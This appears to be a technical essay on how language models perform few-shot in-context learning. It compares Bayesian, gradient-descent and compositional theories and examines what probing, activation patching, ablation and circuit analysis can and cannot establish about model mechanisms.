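Recognising a chain amounts to Bayesian inference, which means updating the probability of each possibility as evidence comes in. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that language models treat few-shot prompts the same way. As Hahn and Goyal (2023) summarise the proposal in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, training text comes from a mixture of sources, such as biographies, news articles and tweets. Xie and colleagues represent each source as a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose unseen states determine which words appear. A prompt that lists famous people and their nationalities looks like a series of extracts from biographies, so the language model continues it as one.

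In simplified form, let t be a task and D the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n). If the choice of inputs doesn't depend on the task, then

P(t | D) is proportional to P(t) × P(y₁ | x₁, t) × … × P(y_n | x_n, t)

P(y | x, D) = sum over t of P(y | x, t) × P(t | D)

The first line multiplies the task's prior probability, which reflects how common the task was in training, by the probability of each example's output under that task. The second line averages the tasks' answers to the query, weighting each answer by its task's updated probability.

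The pair "sheep → sheep" fits both copying and pluralising. Suppose these are the only two tasks, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and each gives its correct output a probability of 0.98 and the other task's output 0.01. The first example, "sheep → sheep", multiplies both priors by 0.98 and leaves their ratio unchanged. The second example, "cat → cats", gives 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for copying and 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392 for pluralising. Dividing each by their sum, 0.398, gives the probabilities in the last row of the table.

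| Examples so far | Copying | Pluralising | "dogs" as the answer to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| sheep → sheep | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| sheep → sheep, cat → cats | 1.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

Pretrained models show some of this behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma and Llama models give ambiguous pairs such as "put → put" less weight than clear ones. Random labels often do little harm in classification, as one would expect if the prompt mainly identifies a familiar task. But the formula multiplies the examples' probabilities, so their order shouldn't matter. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an example's weight in ordinary prompts depended largely on its position. A Bayesian account could explain this if nearby text is more informative in ordinary documents, but it would need a different formula.

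Tasks that are unlikely to have occurred in training are a bigger problem for the theory. Large models can learn arbitrary numbers as labels, and a list of known tasks can hardly include every such assignment. One can always lengthen the list, but the theory then rules out very little unless someone specifies the tasks and their prior probabilities in advance. Gibson and colleagues could do this because they had generated all the chains themselves, so they could compare the network's output with exact Bayesian predictions. Nobody can do the same for the text of the web. Hahn and Goyal add that applying the theory to few-shot prompts also requires assuming that similar texts about different people or things tend to appear next to each other in the training data.

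### Gradient descent on linear problems

Another group of theories holds that a transformer fits a small model to the examples during the forward pass. Tong and Pehlevan credit von Oswald and colleagues and Akyürek and colleagues with the proposal that it does this by gradient descent, the same method that sets a network's weights in training. The standard case is the regression task described above. To find w, one reduces the squared error on the examples,

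E(w) = ½ × sum of (y_i − w · x_i)²

by moving w a small distance in the direction that lowers E fastest. Starting from w = 0, one move with step size η gives

w = η × sum of y_i x_i

and the prediction for the query x_q is therefore

w · x_q = η × sum of y_i (x_i · x_q)

An attention head without its softmax can carry out one step of gradient descent on the linear model y = wx, starting from w = 0. The query is x_q, the keys are the example inputs x_i, and the values are the outputs y_i. Further layers can carry out more steps if they also keep track of the remaining errors. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the query is 3, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The first step gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1 and a prediction of 3. The next two steps give predictions of 4.5 and 5.25, which approach the right answer, 6.

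This shows that attention can do gradient descent, but it doesn't show that trained models do. Accurate predictions aren't enough to show that either, because several methods give almost the same answer on linear problems. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs also came close to the lowest possible error without attention heads to carry out these steps. Better evidence would be a pretrained model in which each layer corrects the errors left by the previous one.

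The one-step formula also predicts that each example's output should count in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. Something similar happens in text classification, where attention heads match a new sentence with examples of the same class and copy their labels. For capitals and past tenses, Bakalova and colleagues found no sign that answers depend on such matching. The model could still be fitting a more abstract variable, such as the relation itself, and looking up the answer in later layers. But the regression results don't show this, and Hahn and Goyal point out that this line of work doesn't explain how training on ordinary text would produce such an algorithm.

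### Compositional structure in the training text

Hahn and Goyal's own theory replaces the fixed list of tasks with an unlimited set built from reusable parts. They treat documents as the output of a grammar that combines operations such as "capital of" or "do this for every item in a list". A document's description is the tree of operations that generated it, and its description length D is the number of nodes in the tree. A tree's probability is at least e^(−ρD), where ρ is a constant, so shorter descriptions have a higher guaranteed minimum probability. For the Peru prompt, "list countries with their capitals" is a short description. "Alternate between the capital and the largest city" takes more operations, so the model should prefer it only if the examples require it.

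Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor with unlimited training data and capacity. It answers a series of n queries, each time with all the earlier pairs as examples. On average over the choice of inputs,

total number of errors ≤ c × (R_n + D)

Here D is the description length of the task, and R_n measures how much longer a description becomes when it repeats an operation for n different inputs. The constant c depends on the grammar, but not on the task or on n. If the right-hand side stays at 8 however long the prompt gets, the predictor makes at most 8 errors in 100 answers, or 8%, and at most 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%. Errors are limited because each one provides information about the rule, and a short rule doesn't contain much information. If the language has no short way to express repetition, R_n grows too fast for the guarantee to hold.

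Hahn and Goyal trained transformers with 14 to 85 million weights on artificial documents about a world of, in most experiments, 30 objects and 10 functions. Models trained on documents from a compositional grammar had nearly perfect few-shot accuracy on simple functions and did better than chance on harder tasks. Models trained on documents from five hidden Markov models, closely based on Xie and colleagues' design, showed no few-shot ability on these tasks. Models trained on lists of input-output pairs learned to apply a single function but nothing more complex. Few-shot learning did not develop when the researchers removed either loops from the grammar or its way of introducing a new object related to an earlier one. Removing if-then rules made no noticeable difference.

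In another test, two of the functions never occurred in the same training document. Even the largest model couldn't apply one after the other when it had to answer directly, but the smallest could when it wrote the intermediate result first. Pretrained models have similar difficulty with two-hop questions about facts they learned separately.

Hahn and Goyal also tested text-davinci-003 on random ten-letter strings, using operations such as reversing the string and swapping its first and last letters. As the theory predicts, the model needed more examples for tasks with longer definitions. Liu and colleagues found that models usually learn composed tasks after their parts. This also fits the theory, though many other explanations would predict it.

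Hahn and Goyal's theory fits word reversal less well, because the rule is short, yet GPT-3 almost never reversed a word correctly with 100 examples. They could reply that reversal has a long description in the grammar of ordinary text, or that the theorem doesn't cover a finite model that reads tokens instead of letters. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute until someone can measure description lengths in real text. Each artificial document also repeats much more of its structure than natural language does, which probably helps few-shot learning.

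### Tasks as points in a small subspace

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, connect the statistical theories with function vectors. They start from the same regression problem but assume that related tasks differ in only a few respects. If the input has d dimensions, the weights are w = Uβ, where U is a fixed matrix with d rows and a much smaller number r of columns. Only the r numbers in β change from task to task. With z = Uᵀx for the relevant part of the input, the prediction of ridge regression, which favours small weights, splits into two terms:

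prediction = z · β̂ + leakage

Here β̂ is the estimate of β from the examples. Its error depends on r, not d, so a few examples can be enough even when the input is very large. The leakage comes from correlations between the relevant and irrelevant parts of the input.

In this linear setting, the Bayesian and regression accounts agree exactly. If β has a standard normal prior and the noise has variance σ², the Bayesian estimate is the same as the ridge estimate with a suitable penalty. With a single relevant dimension, it is

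β̂ = (sum of z_i y_i) / (σ² + sum of z_i²)

For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a noise variance of 1, β̂ is 10/6, or about 1.67. The prediction for 3 is then 5 instead of 6, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. On such problems, a network whose predictions match the Bayesian ones perfectly could be doing either Bayesian inference or regression.

For language models, Tang and colleagues predict that a few directions in the residual stream carry most of the information about the task. They tested this on Llama-3-8B with 34 relations, such as country to capital, and 12 examples per prompt. At layer 30, they found that 68 to 73 directions, out of 4,096 dimensions, were enough to capture 98% of the relationship between the residual stream and the target outputs. They then copied activations from a prompt with consistent examples into one with corrupted examples and the same query.

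| Activations copied at layer 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| The 73 selected dimensions | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| All dimensions | 65.5% |

With consistent examples, the model scored 66.0%, so the 73 dimensions restored 20.5 of the 26 points lost. The researchers also used these directions to replace one relation with another for the same entity. The model then gave the new relation's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with about 2% to 3% when they used the same number of random directions or directions from an unrelated task.

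The information that changes the answer is therefore concentrated in a few directions, but it may not be about the task. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so the model has probably computed the answer by layer 30. Function vectors work best much earlier and stop working when added late. The number of directions also suggests that they carry more than the relation. If the target data contained only which of the 34 relations each prompt used, the method could find at most 34 directions. The other directions probably distinguish between answers within a relation, such as Lima and Cairo.

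In both experiments, the copied activations came from a run with the same query or entity, so they could have contained the answer rather than the relation. Copying the 73 dimensions from a prompt that ends in "Egypt" into one that ends in "Peru" would test this. The model should still answer "Lima" if the dimensions encode the relation, but "Cairo" if they encode the answer.

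## What each kind of test can establish about mechanism

A claim about mechanism covers the steps a model goes through and where they happen. Each kind of test rules out some explanations but not others. For example, the activations that Tang and colleagues copied in Llama-3-8B could have held either the relation or the answer, and most experiments on few-shot prompts leave a similar ambiguity.

### Two procedures with the same answers

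Suppose a model forms plurals correctly. It might look up each noun in a stored table, or it might add an *s*.

| Input | Stored table | Rule: add *s* |
|---|---|---|
| cat | cats | cats |
| dog | dogs | dogs |
| river | rivers | rivers |
| blick | no entry | blicks |
| child | children | childs |

The first three words can't show whether a model uses a table of plurals or a rule that adds "s", and neither can a thousand more regular nouns if the table contains them all. An invented noun such as "blick" can, because it isn't in the table and only the rule gives an answer. "Child" can too, because the table gives "children" and the rule gives "childs". A model that answers both "blicks" and "children" can't be using either the table or the rule alone.

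Giving "blicks" as the plural of the invented word "blick" doesn't prove that a model applies a rule, since it might copy the ending from a similar word such as "brick". An invented word that resembles "child", such as "skild", would test this, because copying would give "skildren" instead of "skilds". A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a right one, because the tokeniser may split an invented word into unfamiliar pieces, and a model that has learned the rule may then fail to process the word.

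The shortcuts in two-hop questions pose the same problem, except that the model uses a stored link instead of a table. For capitals, however, no new input can help, because the model needs a stored link in any case. The open question there is how the examples lead the model to use that link.

Sometimes researchers can test a network on every possible input and still not know which procedure it uses. The logical function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both procedures give the correct output for all four possible inputs. When A and B are both 1, the two intermediate results are 1 and 1 in the first procedure and 0 and 0 in the second, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

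### Information that is present and information the model uses

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a large gap between what a probe can read from an activation and what changes the model's answer. They gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five-example prompts for eight tasks, including capitalising a word, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number and giving an antonym. To build the probe, they averaged the activations for each task, then assigned each new activation to the task with the nearest average. From layer 4 on, the probe classified the task with 100% accuracy at the last token of the last example and at the separator.

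They then tried to switch the model's task by averaging the activation at the last example token over ten prompts for one task and inserting it into prompts for another. This failed at all 28 layers. Setting the activation to zero in layer 14 didn't lower accuracy either. But when they replaced the activations at all the example tokens in layer 8, the model capitalised the query instead of repeating it in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the activations at the example outputs worked 94% of the time, and replacing only those at the example inputs never worked.

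The 96% comes from a favourable pair of tasks. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, but their full table of pairs averages about 12%. The table uses ten test inputs per pair, so a pair that scored zero could have a true rate of up to about 28%. Some of the high scores are also doubtful. Moving capitalisation into prompts about doubling numbers was counted as a success every time, but numbers have no capital form, so a model that just copied the number would have passed. In three other models with 1 to 2 billion weights, the favourable pair scored between 40% and 90%.

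Cheng and Zhang intervened at the last example token, the separator and the first token of the query, but apparently not at the final token of the prompt, where function vectors act. Their experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the task is distributed over the example outputs and that intervention at a single position fails. When they replaced one activation in the last example, the final position could still get information from the other four examples. The replacement would be expected to fail if, as Bakalova and colleagues found, the final position gathers information from every output.

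Hendel and colleagues had already tested the final position in other models. They gave a model examples of one task and replaced the activation at the last arrow with one from another task. When the examples asked for the next letter and the inserted activation came from a capitalising task, the model capitalised 77% of the time. In 78% of cases it gave the first item of a list when the examples asked for the last, and in 95% it gave the gerund when they asked for the past tense. A single position can override all the examples if the answer forms there. Averaging over prompts isn't necessary, since Hendel and colleagues' procedure takes its vector from a single prompt, although Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors work because such averaging captures distributed information.

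The two sets of results are compatible if the task information starts out at the example outputs and reaches the final position in later layers. In Cheng and Zhang's favourable pair, replacing all the example tokens worked 96% of the time in layer 8, 30% in layer 12 and 10% in layer 16. By then, the task information would already have reached the final position. The results also depend on the kind of task. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a vector at the final position worked as well as real examples for a knowledge task, provided it came from a prompt with at least three examples. On a categorisation task, it left the model near the chance level of 50%.

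The perfect probe score is also limited evidence that the model has inferred a rule, because a probe can often recognise the task from the form of the output. The last example token, for instance, is part of a capitalised word in one task and a digit in another. At that token, the probe was already right 75% of the time after the first layer, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight tasks.

Tests that add noise have a similar weakness. Adding noise to the first query token in layers 0 to 14 reduced accuracy by 53% to 100%, which Cheng and Zhang take as evidence that the query position is necessary. But this token is part of the word the model has to transform, so damaging it would spoil the answer even if all the information about the task were somewhere else.

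### Removing a component and inserting it

A component is necessary if the model fails without it. It is sufficient, in a given setting, if inserting its activation into a run that lacks the information restores the answer. Both properties depend on the rest of the model as well as the component.

Suppose two attention heads signal "capital of" at the last arrow, and later layers output "Lima" if the total signal is at least 2. Either head is enough if each sends a signal of 3, but the model needs both if each sends 1.5. For the insertion columns in this table, the researchers start from a shuffled prompt in which neither head sends a signal.

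| Signal per head | Both intact | One removed | Both removed | One inserted | Both inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (redundant) | 6, Lima | 3, Lima | 0, wrong | 3, Lima | 6, Lima |
| 1.5 (dependent) | 3, Lima | 1.5, wrong | 0, wrong | 1.5, wrong | 3, Lima |

If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, removing one head at a time would miss both, because the answer is lost only when both are removed. Inserting one head at a time would reveal these redundant heads but miss dependent heads, which work only together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point by comparing redundant components to an OR gate and dependent ones to an AND gate.

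The score that selects function-vector heads comes from inserting one head at a time, so it can miss heads that work only in combination. Removing whole groups of heads, as in ablation with exclusion, makes it less likely that a redundant head hides the effect, but that head may be outside the group. Testing every combination isn't practical, because GPT-J's 448 heads form about 100,000 pairs and more than 10¹³⁴ possible groups.

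A backup component may also become active only after the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a Chinchilla model with 7 billion weights and factual prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. They applied the unembedding to the layer's output to see how much it directly raised the score of the model's top answer, and they replaced the output with one from another prompt to see how far that score fell.

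One would expect the replacement to do at least as much damage as the loss of the direct contribution, because it also deprives later layers of information. For most layers and prompts, it did less. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the top answer's score, also lowered it less. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

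| Contribution to the answer's score | Intact | First attention layer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 4 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 1 | 2 |
| Late MLP layers | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

The first layer directly contributes 4, but replacing it lowers the total by only 2 because later layers compensate. To tell whether a small drop reflects compensation or a component that does little, researchers need to measure the component's contribution in the intact model and check whether the outputs of later layers change after the ablation.

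A large loss after disabling neurons can also be misleading, because it doesn't show that the neurons carry information about the particular question. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27% on two-option questions about capitals. Disabling 12 random neurons had almost no effect, which by the usual standards is good evidence that the selected neurons matter. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their activations from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model depended on their usual level, which carried no detectable information about the particular country or city.

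### The choice of corrupted prompt and measure

Activation patching compares a run on a clean prompt with a run on a corrupted one, so the result depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two common methods on GPT-2 XL. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name or replaced the name with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". The effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with the replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

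Noise produces inputs unlike anything in training, and it can disrupt parts of the model unrelated to the missing fact. In another test, GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads normally gave 58% of their attention to "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the second "John", this fell to 26%, and the first "John" received 21%. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones, which keeps the prompt ordinary.

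Patching has limits too, because it misses components that behave the same way in both prompts. For example, a head that only signals "the answer is a capital city" might do so in both a correct prompt about capitals and a shuffled one. The results also depend on which words are changed. In Zhang and Nanda's tests on the sentence about John and Mary, changing the second "John" missed most of the three heads that copy the answer, while changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

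Whether a test detects a head's effect also depends on how success is measured. Suppose a head lowers the right answer's score by 1 relative to a single competitor. If the answer started at a probability of 50%, it falls to 27%, a loss of 23 points. If it started at 3%, it falls to 1.1%, a loss of about 2 points. The effect on the scores is the same, but the second loss in probability is easy to mistake for noise. For this reason, Zhang and Nanda missed one of two heads known to work against the right name when they measured probability, but found both when they measured the difference between the two names' scores.

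The function-vector score is also a change in probability. Because a probability can't fall below zero, the score may miss heads that work against an answer, especially on tasks where the shuffled examples already make that answer improbable. This limit applies to every model, but the sizes of these effects may differ in models larger than those Zhang and Nanda tested, which had up to 6 billion weights.

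### Patching a single direction

Researchers often want to know which part of an activation carries a piece of information, so they patch only one direction in it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a path the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies its input, x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

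output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit)

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work. Now run the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the activation for x = 5, h′ = (5, 0, 5), along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

patched activation = h + [(h′ − h) · v] v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

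output = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The patch took a difference in the first unit and put part of it into the second unit, which is normally inactive. The network now gives the right output for x = 5, as if the direction v carried the value of x, even though the third unit, the only one that affects the output in an ordinary run, still has the value 1.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that such directions should be common in the MLP layers of real models. They detect these directions by keeping only the part of a direction that can affect the next layer and checking whether patching along that part still works.

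Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They regard these directions as facts about how a network distributes information, and they show that a direction everyone accepts can fail the proposed check. In the tiny network, the accepted direction is (0, 0, 1), the third unit. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the result depends on the length of the vector. If the readable part is rescaled to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, the output is 5 for both the accepted direction and the misleading one. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the accepted direction's 1.8. In this example, the check can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling.

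Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. On the task with John and Mary, patching a direction in GPT-2's MLP layers made the model give the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although it normally solves 91.6% of these sentences. Makelov and colleagues had mainly measured how far the scores of the two names shifted, and those scores can shift substantially without changing the model's answer.

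The two teams disagree partly about terminology, but both accept that a patch along one direction can change the output through units that are inactive in an ordinary run. Producing the right change in the answer therefore isn't enough to show how the model normally works. The risk of being misled in this way is smaller for function vectors built from real head outputs than for trained ones. Before relying on a trained vector, researchers should at least check that the model's activations on ordinary prompts vary along the part of the vector that affects later layers.

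### Several circuits for one task

A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to carry out a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one circuit and one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to test every part.

Many different subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own. A single subnetwork could also have several consistent interpretations, which assigned different logic gates to the same neurons. The team then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's variables should. They found perfect matches for each algorithm in several places, so more interventions of the same kind would not have helped them choose between the two.

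Researchers can test every combination of neurons in a language model if they limit themselves to a small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports results for all 4,096 combinations of 12 neurons on each of about ten two-hop chains per model. One chain led from *The Lion King* through Simba, its main character, to Scar. Giving the neurons the activations they had for the first question alone usually made the model answer with the middle term, "Simba". Two combinations that shared no neurons could each shift the model's preference this way in 3 of 10 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Activations from an unrelated chain also greatly reduced the right answer's lead, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than information about Simba.

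*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such alternatives. A large model contains so many possible combinations of connections that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same final vector. If the right answer scores clearly higher than the others, the small differences between these vectors don't change the prediction. The proof shows that alternatives exist, but not that they would all behave alike on new inputs.

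How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose two separate groups of heads can each bring the relation "capital of" to the last arrow. Neither group would be the only mechanism, but the relation would still arrive there before later layers look up the capital. Finding a second group can therefore refute a claim about particular heads without refuting a claim about the order of steps. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic standard, which accepts any explanation that allows researchers to predict and control the network's behaviour, but meeting that standard isn't enough to show how the network really reaches its answers.

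A task may also have several mechanisms because researchers have grouped different problems under one name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants from four tasks and three models. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other. This is a reason to test a few-shot circuit for capitals on new prompt layouts as well as new countries, especially since function vectors depend on the prompt's format.

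A circuit can also be too general to explain a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP layers, stay much the same across examples of one task but overlap heavily with circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. Some overlap is expected if related tasks share steps, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work that found both shared and task-specific parts in circuits for editing strings. Before claiming that a circuit is responsible for capitals, researchers should check that removing it damages an unrelated task less.

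### Tests that narrow the choice

An experiment is most informative when competing explanations predict different words. Suppose researchers think certain heads carry the relation to the last arrow of the Peru prompt. The heads might instead carry the answer itself, or a constant signal that later layers need on every prompt. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers can replace the heads' outputs with those from a prompt ending in "Egypt", using either capitals or languages as the task.

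| Source of the inserted outputs | Heads carry the relation | Heads carry the answer | Heads send a constant signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, capitals | Lima | Cairo | Lima |
| Egypt, languages | Spanish | Arabic | Lima |

Each explanation predicts a different result for the prompt about Egypt's language. The prompt about Egypt's capital is a control. If the heads carry the relation and moving their outputs does no damage, the model should still answer "Lima". Many kinds of damage can make a model lose "Lima", but few would make it answer "Spanish", so a predicted change to a particular word is much better evidence than a fall in accuracy. Lindsey and colleagues ran this kind of test when they replaced Texas with California, as did Yang and colleagues when they exchanged activations between ABA and ABB prompts.

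Blocking every other route shows whether the proposed route is enough on its own, and removing the heads while measuring activity in later layers shows whether other heads compensate. Researchers should repeat both tests with countries and layouts they didn't use to select the heads, and run them on an equal number of other heads for comparison. An explanation that passes all these tests has few obvious alternatives, though another group of heads might still be able to do the same job. The tests also wouldn't show how the later layers retrieve "Lima", or why training produced this mechanism rather than another.

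### From open models to closed ones

Every intervention described here requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers usually have this access only for open models. For closed models, they have to rely on the models' answers and, at best, token probabilities. Developers can run these experiments on their own models, as Anthropic did on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but most work on few-shot prompts uses open models with at most about 70 billion parameters.

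A closed model that gives the same answers as an open one may reach them differently. It may have memorised links that a smaller model has to work out in two steps, or it may have more backup components, so that removing the same kind of head does less damage. Size is also not the only thing that matters, as the contrast between Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B shows. Results that hold across several model families and sizes are a better basis for guessing about larger systems, but developers rarely publish enough about the design and training of closed models to show whether the comparison is fair.

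Outsiders can still test predictions about a closed model's errors. If the model classifies reviews by copying the labels of similar examples, changing the label of the most similar example should affect its answer more than changing the label of an unrelated one. If it doesn't, that explanation is probably wrong for this model. If it does, the result supports the explanation, but it also supports any other explanation in which similar examples get more weight.
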